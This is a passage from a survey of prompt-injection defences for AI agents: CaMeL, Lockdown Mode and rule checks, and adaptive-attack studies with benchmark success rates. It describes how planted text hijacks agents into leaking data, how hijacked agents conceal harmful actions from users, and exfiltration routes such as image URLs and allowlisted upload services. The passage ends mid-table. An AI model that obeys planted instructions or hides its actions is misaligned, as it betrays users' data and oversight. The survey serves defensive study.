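CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, avoids some of these problems by settling what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have edited.

CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

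```
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a line requires reading the notes, the interpreter passes them to the quarantined model, which can pick out a name or an address but has no tools. The interpreter stores the answers in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.

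Suppose the attacker has added a line to the notes telling any AI system to delete the user's files. The quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't delete anything, and the program has no step that deletes files. Willison had proposed this part of the design in 2023 as the "Dual LLM pattern". The DeepMind researchers noticed that the attacker could instead write a false address for Bob. The program would then run as planned and send the document to the attacker.

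CaMeL attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it and anything derived from it count as untrusted. Before the last line runs, the interpreter applies a rule for sending email, such as requiring that the user already trusts the recipient. If Bob's real address is on the user's list, the email goes out. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

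The outcome then depends on whether the user looks carefully. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people tire of approving one action after another. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through himself. CaMeL also can't stop the notes from being wrong, so if the attacker changes a date in them, a summary will probably repeat the wrong date.

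Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday office tasks while planted text tries to hijack them. They reported in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, or about one-twelfth fewer. *ToolFence* (2026) compared several defences and found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, because its programs are usually longer than ordinary tool requests.

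### When one protected agent calls another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but companies increasingly use a coordinating agent that hands out work to others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built such a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, another searched a database, and the third sent messages. They asked the system to message Julie on Slack with a summary of some job applicants' details. They had planted an instruction in the database to send the details to an outside email address as well.

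The coordinator and the database agent both treated the planted text as data, and their programs didn't change. The coordinator then asked the messaging agent to send the summary to Julie, and included the summary in the request. The messaging agent treated everything in the request as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the planted instruction in the summary and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the stranger, even though each agent had followed its own rules correctly.

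Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran a benchmark with five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. The 0.2% figure understates the risk from an attacker who knows about the gap between agents, because most of the benchmark's attacks didn't exploit that gap and such an attacker can target it every time. The researchers also argue mathematically that, under a mild assumption about what the agents can do, the guarantee fails in every system with two or more individually protected agents and a tool that returns untrusted text.

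Their fix is a new protocol that, like a parameterised query, separates instructions from untrusted text. The coordinator sends the two through separate channels, and the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instruction. With the protocol, the attack success rate fell to 0.0%. Agents completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models. If that trend continues, this kind of security will reduce task completion less as models improve, even though the security doesn't come from the models.

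Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, work on a different weakness. CaMeL checks each action when the program reaches it, so a long job may fail at its last step. Suppose a company lets an agent respond to security alerts, but requires approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network:

$$\text{Always}\big(\text{isolated}(host) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(host)\big)$$

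CaMeLoT converts the privileged model's program into a map of its possible paths, and a standard tool called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of that path and can rewrite the program, for example by adding a request for approval. This check happens before the program calls any tools, so there is nothing to undo. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe program.

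The same method can check that something good will eventually happen, such as an open incident ticket being closed. A monitor that only blocks actions can't require this. But a plan that includes closing the ticket can still go wrong when it runs. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the software around the model refuse to accept a task as finished without evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own report. For a bug fix, that evidence could be a fresh run of the developer's tests. The paper found such a check documented in only two of the twelve public agent systems it examined.

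### The lethal trifecta and Lockdown Mode

Most people who use agents can't rebuild them around CaMeL. In June 2025, Willison gave them a simpler rule, which is to avoid what he calls the lethal trifecta. An agent has this trifecta if it can read private data, is exposed to content an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can easily trick such an agent into sending out the data.

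Removing any one of the three prevents that theft. An assistant that can't send anything can read the user's files and strangers' emails without leaking the files, though a hostile email may still make it write nonsense. But an agent can communicate in many ways that don't look like sending a message. If it loads an image from an attacker's website, the image's address can contain the stolen text, and so can a link that the user clicks. The rule also covers only theft, so an agent with no outside connection can still delete the files.

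OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that uses fixed rules to restrict outside communication. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February and began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages. If a hostile page contains an instruction to visit an address that includes the user's salary, no request leaves OpenAI's network, and the attacker learns nothing. OpenAI also switches off some features for which it can't give a strong guarantee. The restrictions affect Agent Mode, Deep Research, file downloads and images in responses.

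Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last stage of a data theft, when the data leaves. It doesn't stop prompt injection itself. OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes, warns that hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still affect an answer's accuracy.

The evidence that it works is its design. OpenAI's announcement includes no attack success rate, and a low rate would add little unless the testers had looked for gaps in the rules. Administrators can make exceptions for particular apps and actions, and each exception needs its own argument that it is safe. Similar rules in earlier products had gaps. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that was limited to a list of approved addresses. The attack worked because the list included Anthropic's upload service, where an attacker could have an account.

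Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode but observed that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users from a determined data thief. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT therefore has two standards of assurance, and the stricter one removes many of the features that make it an agent.

### What a formal proof covers

The arguments for monitors, interpreters and network rules hold only if the code that implements them has no serious bugs. A formal proof can remove much of the need to assume this. It shows that the code meets a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do, on every input the specification covers. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

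The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). Verifying it took 20 person-years. The original proof showed that the kernel's code did what its specification required, assuming the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

A proof can also cover much less than that. It might show only that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, without showing that the program works correctly.

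For decades, the main practical objection to proving software correct has been the effort it takes. If AI models can reduce that effort, it may become practical for developers to prove that an agent's reference monitor enforces its policy correctly. They wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the proof checker rejects any faulty step. They would still have to read the specification, because a valid proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

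Memory safety is fairly easy to specify. Whatever a program is for, it must never read or write outside the memory it has been given. A request like "Send Bob the document he asked for" is much harder to specify. The user may know two Bobs, the document may exist in several versions, and Bob may have since left the company. A specification would have to settle these questions in terms a program can check, and most of that work would be useless for the user's next request.

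According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a formal policy correctly translates a user's words only if the two agree about every action in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check this directly, because the words are ambiguous and often depend on undefined terms such as "sensitive". Any automatic check of the translation is therefore probabilistic too. CaMeL has the same limit. If the privileged model misinterprets the request and writes the wrong program, the interpreter will still run it.

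### What fixed rules cost in usefulness

People want agents partly because nobody has to specify in advance everything an agent may do. Fixed rules remove some of this flexibility, often deliberately. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their designs protect agents by preventing them from "solving arbitrary tasks".

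Even a small job can need more than one policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer using a browser agent on GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The programmer first asks the agent to post a comment on issue 745 saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else. Then the programmer asks for a summary of the issue. The agent now needs different permissions, and it has already read text that strangers may have written. Clearing its memory before setting a new policy would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

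The issue may also turn out to depend on another one. A helpful assistant would read both and cover them in its summary. It would then be changing its task because of something it read on a web page, as happens in a prompt injection. A model can often judge from context whether such a change is reasonable, which a fixed rule usually can't do. But letting a model decide brings back the weakness the rules were meant to avoid.

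Bhattarai and Vu reply that every useful deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that a developer can add any legitimate action to the list of allowed actions. They set a target of losing less than 10% of completed tasks. Their reply is reasonable for foreseen tasks, but it doesn't help much with a general assistant whose users keep inventing new tasks.

Researchers have paid less attention to these controls than to training. Ng and colleagues counted titles among 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2023 to 2025 and found 8 to 12 times as many about making models safe in training as about controls around deployed models. Titles are a crude measure of attention, but the gap is large.

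Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested how much usefulness is lost. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% stated no requirement precise enough to verify. For instance, an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe" doesn't help a programmer unless someone defines the word. They then took 126 requirements from the rules for an airline's customer service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and nearly all of those needed only simple checks. For example, before cancelling a ticket, the code can check that it belongs to the person asking.

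Next they ran the agents with and without these checks. In both conditions the model also had the rules in its instructions.

| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

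The checks blocked every action that would have broken an enforceable rule, so violations of those rules necessarily fell to zero. More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks on as without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that refusals help because the model can learn from the error message what was wrong and try something else. The airline gains could be due to chance, as there were only 50 tasks. Even so, the results count against the idea that fixed rules always make agents less useful.

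They are much weaker evidence about general-purpose agents. All three agents had a narrow job and a short list of tools. Of the 80 benchmarks, 55 tested general-purpose agents, and none of those 55 included verifiable rules that applied across all of an agent's tasks. The checks also did not cover the remaining 26% of requirements, which concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense.

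A developer can sometimes make one of those requirements enforceable by changing it. The airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, but code can't reliably detect whether a customer has asked. Hong and colleagues suggest that the code could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I want my money back" would then get nothing, and the airline would have to decide whether it prefers that to the model's occasional mistakes.

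## Experiments in which attackers adapt to the defence

CaMeL's designers can explain why a planted instruction won't add a step to the agent's program, whatever the instruction says. Developers who train a model to ignore hostile text, or who filter its input, have no such argument. They have to attack the defence and count how often the attacks succeed, and that count depends heavily on what the attackers knew about the defence.

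### Why a fixed set of attacks can mislead

Willison objected to a filter that stops 99% of past attacks because attackers will look for attacks it misses. Past attacks are also a poor sample of what attackers will try. If the people who wrote last year's hostile emails faced an agent with no filter, they had no reason to disguise their attacks.

A benchmark score averages the loss over a set of examples. When someone is attacking, the quantity that matters is closer to this:

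$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

For each example, the attacker picks the most damaging change δ from the set Δ of possible changes. Testers can rarely compute this change, so they search for it. If they search badly, they find only changes that do mild damage, and the defence looks strong.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that security engineers also use "adaptive" for an attacker who keeps trying and learns from each attempt. Many of the studies below involve both kinds of adaptation.

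A typical study goes like this:

1. The researchers take a published defence and set it up as its designers did.
2. They write down what the attacker knows and can change, and keep to the limits under which the designers claimed it was secure.
3. They work out which part of the defence does the work, and search for inputs that get past that part and still achieve the attacker's goal.
4. They compare their success rate with the one the designers reported.

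One success is enough to refute a claim that the defence works. A failed attempt proves much less, as Anderson said of tiger teams.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Researchers first learned this from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually make one by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

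| Study | Defences examined | Outcome | Share of such defences already tested against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* | 10 | All 10 defeated | Close to none |
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* | 9 | 6 defeated fully, 1 partly | About a third |
| Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | 13 | All 13 defeated | Nearly all |

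Carlini and Wagner studied detectors, which try to spot and reject altered images. One group had trained a digit classifier with an extra category for adversarial examples. The classifier caught 98.5% of them when the attacker didn't know about the extra category. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to fool this detector as well as the classifier, they succeeded every time, and they had to alter the images only about 10% more.

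Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined worked by making the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness. The classifier still made the same mistakes, but the usual search, which follows the gradient, could no longer find them. When the researchers replaced the step that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness, the search worked again. One of the other two defences trained the classifier on fresh adversarial examples throughout training. The researchers found nothing to contradict its designers' claims, although it classified only 47% of small colour photographs correctly under attack.

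By 2020 designers had taken the criticism seriously, and nearly all tested their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen defences they selected. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own, but no single method would have worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate the failure rate across the whole field. They did report every defence they picked, and the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked.

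### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that practice had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get forbidden output:

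- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text around the input, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check, such as seeing whether the model still does a secret side task after reading the input.

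In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed some text, scored how close it came to working, kept the best attempts and revised them. One version used gradients, and another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to produce more of what had worked. In the third, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, and in the fourth, people did the work by hand.

The rewriting attack provides the clearest comparison. The researchers ran it on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks that CaMeL's designers also used. Each case paired a user's request with an attacker's goal. The program had up to 800 tries at each case, and the attack counted as successful if any try worked.

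| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
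| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 0% of cases, but attacks succeeded in three-quarters of cases once the attacker could revise them. A developer who had run only the fixed attack would have found no failures.

Adaptive attacks also defeated the other five defences. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Attacks on RPO succeeded 98% of the time, and those on Circuit Breakers 100%. StruQ and Data Sentinel failed in every case the researchers tried. The attacks and tasks differed, so these percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

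Some of the defences helped. PIGuard cut the attack success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini a good deal and Gemini hardly at all. The researchers predict that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the program succeeded in 76% of cases even without any information about the defence, and in 95% with full information. Combining filters didn't solve the problem. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had similarly found that, for image classifiers, an ensemble of weak defences was not much harder to beat than its parts.

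In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. As a group, they beat all 40 challenges. They also broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the program attempted, while the program broke 69%. But hundreds of people trying separately have an advantage over a single run of a program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

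Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their experiments because, in most of their scenarios, the agent would have settled its plan before reading the attacker's text, so the attack was bound to fail. Several of the researchers had helped to design CaMeL, so they weren't neutral, but their reason follows from how CaMeL works. They added that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

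### The competition on concealed attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which most attacks had to make an agent take a harmful action, such as marking an urgent contract deadline as read, and give no sign of it in its final answer. Concealment was required because a user who learns what a hijacked agent has done may be able to undo it. Gray Swan AI ran the competition with support from several AI laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 worked.

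Every model failed sometimes. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. These rates are far lower than the 90% and above in the previous study, mainly because the two studies counted differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a case as lost if any of 800 tries succeeded, while Dziemian and colleagues counted each try separately. In the second study, attackers succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Developers publish both kinds of rate in system cards, which report a model's tests at release.

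The total number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. The attackers didn't slow down, as they might have if each model had only a few weaknesses to use up. But they were free to repeat a method that worked, so the straight line doesn't show that they kept finding new weaknesses.

Attacks also carried over from one model to another. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The most successful general strategy was to imitate the model's own reasoning, which fits what Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found, that models identify who is speaking partly by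 style.

Across the 13 models tested, the correlation between capability and resistance to hijacking was weak and could have been chance. The model's family made more difference. This is some evidence against the hope that the problem will fade as models become more capable, but the sample is too small to settle it.

### Training on a larger collection of attacks

Developers often harden an agent by collecting attacks that work and training the agent to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a larger collection produces a safer agent, using two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, and two small models. Each tool attacked each model on 560 practice tasks. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

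The researchers then trained copies of each model on each collection, some by reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, and others by supervised training, which has the model copy correct actions. They attacked the copies on 40 new tasks, using three methods the models hadn't seen. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by whichever method did best.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
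|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on the larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of the four tests. This is correct, but it is weak evidence that the larger collection made the difference. The two collections for Llama-8B were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those tests hardly measure the effect of size. The two Qwen tests do measure it, but they gave opposite results. The comparison also does not show that training made any agent worse than it was before, because it includes only trained agents. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard. According to Zorz, the researchers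 chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them.

The study gives good reason to doubt that a larger collection of attacks must produce a safer agent. According to the researchers, an attack tool that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, keeps rewording it. To check this, they had a language model grade, from 0 to 1, how well the tricks in each collection accounted for a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving after the early rounds. A developer who has trained against 7,000 attacks may have fixed only a handful of weaknesses, which is close to Anderson's complaint about patching.

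He and colleagues also built a tool that is rewarded for finding new attacks. Against agents trained with those attacks, attackers who kept revising their attempts over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. These results come from the designers' own tests, as did the results for the thirteen image defences that were broken in 2020.

### HAWK and the value of surviving attack

Cryptographers also rely on failed attacks. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are unbreakable. People trust them because the designs are public and skilled attackers have spent years failing to break them.

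HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to resist future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental, and nobody had deployed it. It was a third-round candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had come through two years of expert review.

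*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. It worked with one researcher, a theoretical computer scientist who wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped to manage the project. Earlier work had proved that a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack if anyone could find it efficiently, and Mythos found such a symmetry. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, and its short keys were much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, a day after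 Anthropic published.

How much survival proves depends on how likely the attackers were to find a flaw. Suppose a design has a serious flaw with probability *p*, and reviewers would find such a flaw with probability *d*. If they find nothing, the probability that the flaw exists is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If a signature scheme has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and reviewers would catch that flaw with probability *d* = 90%, then the chance of a flaw falls to 9% after they find nothing. If *d* is 50%, it falls only to 33%. These numbers are invented, but HAWK suggests that two years of review could mean a lower *d* than people assumed, because the length of a review doesn't show how many people looked hard.

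AES, the most widely used block cipher, is the better example of survival. It has been a standard since 2001 and has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher. Mythos attacked it too, and made the best attack on a weakened version (7 rounds instead of the usual 10) 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and doesn't work on the full cipher. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reported a similar result in December. Claude had found a theoretical attack on the type of mathematics behind two adopted standards, but the standards themselves remain secure.

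Defences against prompt injection are more likely to have a flaw before testing begins. Given the record since 2017, it would be reasonable to set *p* at 95% for a new filter or training method. If testers who would detect a flaw 90% of the time find nothing, the chance of a flaw is still 66%. Few designers' own tests have come close to that detection rate.

Trust also accumulates less easily in a model than in a cipher. AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack since then is evidence of its security. Developers replace their models often, and a new model can behave quite differently. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. A later change could as easily make the attacks more successful, so somebody has to test each version again. Cryptographers can also respond to a better attack by lengthening the key,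 with a predictable increase in computation, whereas a filter has no setting that makes every attack a million times harder.

### Whether laboratory attackers overstate the risk

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much effort it took to beat. They compared this with cryptography, where security may rest on an attacker's limited computing power only if the attack needs more than anyone could assemble. A defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours isn't secure in that sense.

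Attackers in the 2026 competition had information that real attackers usually lack. They could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger emailing a company's agent usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues accept this and call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, though they didn't test attacks that build up over several turns. Real attackers may also risk being noticed when an attempt fails. The 6,000 failed emails in the public challenge that Willison described are evidence that attacking an agent from outside is harder.

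The objection has less force when applied to the number of tries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting in place, the program typically needed 14 tries in the cases it broke. The highest typical figure for any defence and model was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. Anyone with a modest budget can afford that. If the agent is a commercial product, the attacker doesn't need to make those tries on the victim either. They can open an account, practise on a private copy of the inbox until a message works, and send only that message, so the victim's company would see one email.

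The attacker would still have to guess what the victim's agent can do and what the victim will ask it. This is difficult when the target is one company's internal system, but fairly easy when it is a popular assistant that thousands of people ask to summarise their unread mail. A 95% success rate in the laboratory is therefore good evidence that a determined attacker could beat the defence, but we can't infer much from it about how often users will be hijacked, which also depends on how many people are trying.

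## Attack success rates and what they can prove

The attack success rates in developers' system cards have fallen substantially. In July 2026, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reported that attacks in one benchmark succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts. An attacker's chance of hijacking an agent is much higher than that for some agents and much lower for others, depending on what the agent is doing and who is attacking it.

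### How Gray Swan's benchmark works

The 0.2% figure comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with several AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. It grew out of the competition on concealed attacks that Dziemian and colleagues described. Gray Swan produces a score like this:

1. People compete to make leading models do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.
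2. Gray Swan removes duplicates and keeps attacks that also worked well on other models. The July version had 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, or about 40 each.
3. It runs those attacks on a new model and estimates, for each scenario, the chance that at least one of 1, 10 or 15 attempts will work.
4. It averages those chances over all the scenarios.

The attacks are strong, but they are a fixed collection, and nobody revises them after seeing how the new model responds.

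By September the benchmark had grown to about 1,800 attacks, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 used 37 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used almost the same collection. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | One attempt, July version | Within 15, July version | One attempt, September version | Within 15, September version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
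| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |

On the July version of the benchmark, an attacker given 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Small differences between companies' models are weaker evidence, because Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, and tested Claude without its specific protections against prompt injection. A model also tends to score worse if it was attacked while the benchmark was being made, because some of the attacks were written for it. Anthropic left such models out of its September comparison.

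Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by about a third. The main change was to the attacks. The September tests of Opus 5 also had Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology classifiers switched on, which pass some requests to an older model, so they may account for part of its increase. Opus 5's 2.0% rate applies only to the 1,130 attacks used to measure it, and testing with a different set gave a different rate.

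### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI also reports the share of attacks that its models resist in an internal test. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, taking both figures from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. Although the rates for Astra and GPT-6 Sol differ by less than three percentage points, attacks succeeded nearly 14 times as often on GPT-6 Sol (2.87%) as on Astra (0.21%).

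The attacks in this test come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to hijack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the training rewards GPT-Red when an attack works and rewards the models it attacks when they resist and finish their original task, so each side has to keep improving. OpenAI then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it releases. Astra went through this kind of training before OpenAI tested it with GPT-Red's attacks, so its 99.79% shows that the training worked against that attacker. Gray Swan's attacks came from elsewhere, so the 8.5% is better evidence of how well the training carries over to other attacks.

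The two tests even disagree about which models are safer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's results for the three GPT-5.6 models:

| Model | Attacks that worked, OpenAI's test | Attacks that worked within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's July test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |

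Luna came first in OpenAI's test and last in Gray Swan's. The differences in OpenAI's column are small and may be partly chance, but those in Gray Swan's are large. A buyer choosing among these three models couldn't count on a ranking from one test to hold in another, even though Hardt found that rankings of image classifiers usually held from one dataset to another.

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the collection of attacks. OpenAI recreated the competition's scenarios to compare how often human attackers and GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1, an older model. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Human testers alone would have missed most of the scenarios in which the model could fail.

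### From one attempt to a hundred

An older Gray Swan test best shows how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100.

These figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which has different attacks and scenarios, so they can't be compared with the 0.2% for Opus 5. The drop from 4.7% to 0.2% doesn't show that Claude became more than 20 times as hard to hijack. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 also has two ART charts, one for indirect attacks alone and another that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks, and The Decoder doesn't specify which it used. Anthropic has since stopped reporting ART because its models were scoring near the maximum.

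If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, as in the email filter example, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 4.7%, that gives 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The observed 63% is far lower. The likeliest reason is that the scenarios differ. Suppose that 37% of them never fall to any attack in the collection, while each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of working. This simple model fits the results almost exactly:

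| Attempts | Every scenario equally weak | 37% of scenarios never fall | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
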